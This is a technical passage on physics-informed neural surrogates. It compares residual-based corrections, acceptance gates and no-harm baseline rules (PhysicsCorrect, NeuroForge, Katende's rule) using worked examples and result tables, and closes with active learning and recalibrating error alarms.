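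A correction can make a prediction worse when it starts far from the true solution, as the compressed strip from earlier shows. The strip's rest positions satisfy x − x³ = 0. Suppose the real strip has bowed to x = 1. One correction moves a prediction of 0.9 to 1.02, which cuts the error from 0.1 to 0.02. But it moves a prediction of 0.6 to 5.4, and a prediction of 0.5 to exactly −1, where the residual is zero even though the strip is bowed the wrong way.

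Huang and Perdikaris (2026), in *PhysicsCorrect*, correct every step of a rollout like this and pass the corrected state to the next step. Computing L and solving the system each time would be slow, so they choose a time-stepping scheme whose residual is linear in the new state. L then never changes, and they compute its pseudoinverse only once. On a 64 by 64 grid, computing the pseudoinverse took 8.74 seconds. The correction then raised the time for 200 steps from 0.69 to 0.90 seconds, an increase of 30%, although the paper's abstract gives a figure below 5%.

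In a single step of a two-dimensional flow, the correction cut the relative error from 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. Huang and Perdikaris also tested rollouts of up to 1,000 steps on this flow, on waves and on a chaotic equation, with three kinds of network for each. The correction reduced the error in all nine combinations, by up to a factor of 100.

It is less clear how much the network contributed to these results. If the residual is linear in the new state and L has an inverse, the network's prediction cancels out of the corrected state. For example, suppose a block is 100 degrees warmer than the room and cools according to x′ = −x. With a time step of 0.1, a simple solver requires

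x_new − 100 + 0.1 x_new = 0

so x_new is 90.9. If the network predicts 95, the residual is 4.5, L is 1.1 and the correction is −4.1, which gives 90.9. If it predicts 80, the correction is +10.9, which also gives 90.9. The corrected step is just a solver step, so a fair test would compare it with the same scheme run without a network. This doesn't apply to the chaotic equation, where the residual was nonlinear and L only approximate, and the correction still reduced the error there.

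The method also needs a lot of memory, because the pseudoinverse has an entry for every pair of unknowns. With one unknown per cell, that is 17 million entries for a 64 by 64 grid and 69 billion for a 512 by 512 grid.

### When a lower residual comes with a larger error

Jiang and colleagues ran PhysicsCorrect on their own flow data and got a mean error of 10.7%, compared with 3.5% for an uncorrected Fourier neural operator. At a lower viscosity, the correction reduced the residual at every step but not the error. They attribute this to ill-conditioning, where large errors produce only small residuals.

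The time step may matter as much, because the states in their data are 0.2 apart, compared with 0.01 in the original tests. In the cooling example, a time step 20 times as long would be 2, and the solver's scheme would then give 33.3 degrees when the true answer is 13.5. A network that had learned the true cooling might predict 14, and the correction would move that to 33.3. Part of the gap may also be unrelated to the correction, because the uncorrected network predicts all 20 states at once and the corrected one predicts them one step at a time.

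Jiang and colleagues also tested a slower correction, which adjusts the network's weights for each new case to reduce the residual. The Kolmogorov flow in the table is a turbulent flow driven by a wave-shaped force.

| Problem | Error before | Error after | Factor by which the residual fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes flow, familiar cases | 3.6% | 1.2% | 36 |
| Navier–Stokes flow, new driving force | 55.7% | 1.5% | 700 |
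| Kolmogorov flow, familiar cases | 8.1% | 21.1% | 72 |
| Kolmogorov flow, new viscosity | 31.3% | 4.7% | 1,100 |
| Helmholtz equation, familiar cases | 4.2% | 6.4% | 5 |
| Flow in porous ground, new permeability | 71.4% | 77.9% | 1,100 |

The two largest gains came where the first prediction was poor. This fits the earlier analysis of the residual floor, in which the residual follows the error when the prediction is far from the truth but not when it is close. The last row shows that a poor first prediction does not guarantee success. The correction was also slower than the solver that generated the data, taking 44 seconds against 23 for the first flow and 73 against 15.5 for the Kolmogorov flow. Running that solver as the fallback would also have been more accurate.

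### Why NeuroForge's residual rose

In NeuroForge, Jabbary and Ghanavati's system, the predictions improved while the residual rose. Their correcting network learned from reference solutions and did not try to reduce the residual. They varied the number of correction rounds for one trained network:

| Rounds | Squared error, main velocity | Squared error, surface pressure | Residual | Rank correlation of residual and error |
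|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.92 | 541,000 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 429,000 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2.29 | 337,000 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 2.44 | 308,000 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 15 | 2.58 | 301,000 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The velocity error was lowest after three rounds, then rose slightly along with the residual. The size of the improvement is unreliable, because similar correctors trained from three other seeds left the average velocity error almost unchanged.

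This experiment shows that a better prediction can have a much larger residual. The full first round cut the velocity error by 37%, but a rule that accepted only lower residuals would have rejected it. No step in the experiment minimised the residual, so it doesn't directly test whether doing so would help.

Jabbary and Ghanavati reconcile their result with PhysicsCorrect's by comparing the residual floors, meaning the residual that the reference solution itself leaves in the monitored equation. Reducing the residual corrects a prediction when this floor is near zero, because the prediction with the lowest residual is then close to the right answer. PhysicsCorrect meets this condition when it uses the grid and time step of the training data. NeuroForge's floor is substantial, so it does not meet the condition.

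An experiment by Huang and Perdikaris supports this explanation. They subtracted the reference solution's residual before computing the correction, so that the correction moved the residual toward the floor instead of toward zero. The error fell to 6.1 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ with the ordinary correction, so the floor caused about nine-tenths of the error that the ordinary correction left. This can't be done at run time because it requires the reference solution.

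A small floor is still not enough if large errors can leave small residuals. *Variationally correct operator learning* (Qiu, Dahmen and Chen, 2025) avoids this problem by rewriting the equation as a system with only first derivatives. The residual of that system matches the error up to constant factors, so making the residual small also makes the error small.

Before using any correction, an engineer can apply it to some reference solutions. If it moves them by more than the acceptable error, it will damage good predictions. In the cooling example with the long time step, the correction would move the true answer from 13.5 to 33.3.

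### Accepting a correction only if the residual doesn't rise

The residual can also limit a correction that was computed without it. Jabbary and Ghanavati's acceptance gate applies the correcting network's output only if the residual doesn't rise. If it does rise, the gate halves the correction and tries again, up to four times. If every attempt fails, it leaves the prediction unchanged.

The test of the gate covered 600 corrections to Transolver's predictions, across 200 wings and three training seeds. The gate accepted the full correction in 50.7% of cases and a reduced one in nearly all the others, and refused one. The accepted corrections lowered the true error in 89.3% of cases, by a median of 5.8%. For the averaged predictions of five networks, which were already more accurate, accepted corrections lowered the error in 74.3% of cases, by a median of 2.6%.

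Using the residual to gate a learned correction can work where minimising the residual fails, because the direction of the correction comes from a network trained on reference solutions and the residual only limits its size. The guarantee covers the residual, not the error. The error fell in 89.3% of cases, but that doesn't show that the gate helps, because showing that would require a comparison with applying every correction in full. Full corrections to Transolver's predictions also reduced the squared error in pressure, by 25% on average over five seeds.

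### Networks that read the residual

Jiang and colleagues give the residual to the correcting network as an input. Their error-conditioned neural solver works as follows:

1. A first network predicts the solution.
2. The code computes a map of the prediction's residual.
3. A second network receives the prediction and the map, and outputs a change.
4. The code adds a small fraction of that change, between 3% and 10% in most tests, and returns to step 2.

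Training uses five rounds and penalises only the distance from the reference solution, so the network can raise the residual if that improves the answer. The error was 0.22% on familiar Navier–Stokes flows and 3.1% at a lower viscosity, compared with 3.5% and 13.6% for a Fourier neural operator. A familiar case took 0.19 seconds, about 120 times faster than the solver.

In one of their tests, the error fell to a minimum and then rose with further rounds, although the residual had levelled off. They therefore use a few held-out cases to find the round at which the residual first levels off, and stop there.

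When Jiang and colleagues replaced the residual map with zeros, the corrections stopped reducing the error. Jabbary and Ghanavati found that their corrector didn't need the residual at all. They trained one version with it and one without it from each of five seeds, and the version without it had a slightly lower velocity error every time, by about 4% on average. The two experiments differ in several ways:

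| | Jiang and colleagues | Jabbary and Ghanavati |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Fairly simple two-dimensional equations on square grids | Turbulent flow around wings |
| Residual of the reference solution | Assumed to be close to zero | Substantial |
| Residual input during correction | Recomputed after every change | Fixed while the corrector iterates |
| Control without the residual | Zeros in place of the map | A separate network trained with zeros from the start |

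The network could compute the residual map from the prediction and the problem's inputs, so the map adds no new information. Supplying it saves the network that calculation, which probably matters more when the network has to respond to its own changes over many rounds. The control also matters, because a network that has learned to rely on an input will usually fail when that input is removed. Jiang and colleagues don't make clear whether they retrained the network without the map.

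They expect their method to work better than residual minimisation when the equation is only approximate, but they haven't tested this. Jabbary and Ghanavati's control is weak evidence that the residual input adds little in that situation.

### Keeping a baseline unless the learned answer has a better bound

When a network reconstructs an image or an unknown parameter from measurements, an established method can often provide a baseline. Katende proposes a no-harm rule for choosing between the learned answer and the baseline. For each, the rule computes the error bound described earlier, C × (sum of the residuals + noise level)ᵖ, where C is a stability constant and p is at most 1. It accepts the learned answer if its bound is at most the baseline's bound plus a chosen tolerance, and otherwise returns the baseline. In one of Katende's examples, the bounds are 4.930 for the learned answer and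 5.375 for the baseline, so the rule accepts the learned answer. In another, they are 7.922 and 6.520, so it returns the baseline, and would do so even if the learned answer were more accurate.

If both bounds are valid, the error of the chosen answer can't exceed the baseline's bound plus the tolerance. It can still exceed the baseline's actual error. In the earlier example with two unknowns, P had an error of 0.1 and a bound of 100, while Q had an error of 1 and a bound of 1. If P is the baseline and Q the learned answer, the rule accepts Q and the error grows tenfold. The guarantee still holds because Q's error is below P's bound.

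If the tolerance is zero, the rule picks the answer with the smaller total residual. C and p do not affect the choice, because they are the same for both answers. The constant is needed only to report how large the error could be.

Katende tested the rule in 21,000 simulated attempts to recover the source term of a one-dimensional Poisson equation. The rule accepted the learned answer in 5.9% of trials, and 98.9% of those answers were more accurate than the baseline. But it also rejected a more accurate learned answer in 54.8% of trials, so it used only about a tenth of the available improvements.

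Katende made the "learned" answers in these trials by adding errors to the true source, not by training a network. In three-quarters of the trials, Katende also made the state inconsistent with the source, which raises the physics residual without making the source less accurate. This inconsistency probably explains many of the rejections, so a trained network could have a very different acceptance rate.

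### Choosing new training cases

The fallback solver produces a reference solution for every flagged case it receives, and the team can add these solutions to the training data. With a 10% alarm rate, 1,000 predictions provide 100 new cases without any solver runs beyond the fallback runs.

A team can also look for such cases before users encounter them. *Data-Efficient Neural Operator Training via Physics-Based Active Learning* runs the surrogate on a pool of candidate inputs and scores each prediction by its average residual, scaled for the equation's coefficients. The solver then solves the highest-scoring cases, and the surrogate trains on them before the next round. A second version adds random noise to the scores, which makes the selected cases more varied.

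This method beat random selection but only matched a clustering method that ignores the physics. The viscosities in the tests varied by a factor of ten, and the paper warns that scaling the scores is harder over wider ranges.

A method that chooses cases only by residual may keep selecting similar cases with a high residual floor, because their residuals stay high however well the surrogate learns them. It will also tend to miss cases whose errors lie in null modes. Reserving part of the solver budget for random cases reduces both risks.

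### Rechecking the threshold

Retraining the model or correcting its predictions changes how much error a given residual indicates, so the alarm needs recalibrating afterwards. In NeuroForge's sweep, three rounds of correction made the predictions more accurate but raised their average residual from 0.11 to 0.54. A threshold of 0.3 would pass a prediction with the first residual and flag one with the second. With the Kolmogorov flow, minimising the residual made it 72 times smaller while the error more than doubled, so an alarm with the old threshold would probably have accepted the less accurate predictions.

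A new threshold won't help if the corrected residuals no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. Jiang and colleagues started their corrector from states whose residuals spanned seven orders of magnitude. All ended with about the same residual, but their errors still depended on the starting state. After a correction like this, a better signal is the residual of the original prediction, or something the correction didn't use, such as ensemble spread.

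The recheck should use the complete system, including any correction or gate, on held-out cases that resemble ordinary use. Cases the old alarm flagged are useful for training, but they make a poor calibration set on their own because they are harder than average. A threshold based only on them would usually be too high, so the alarm would miss errors in ordinary use.
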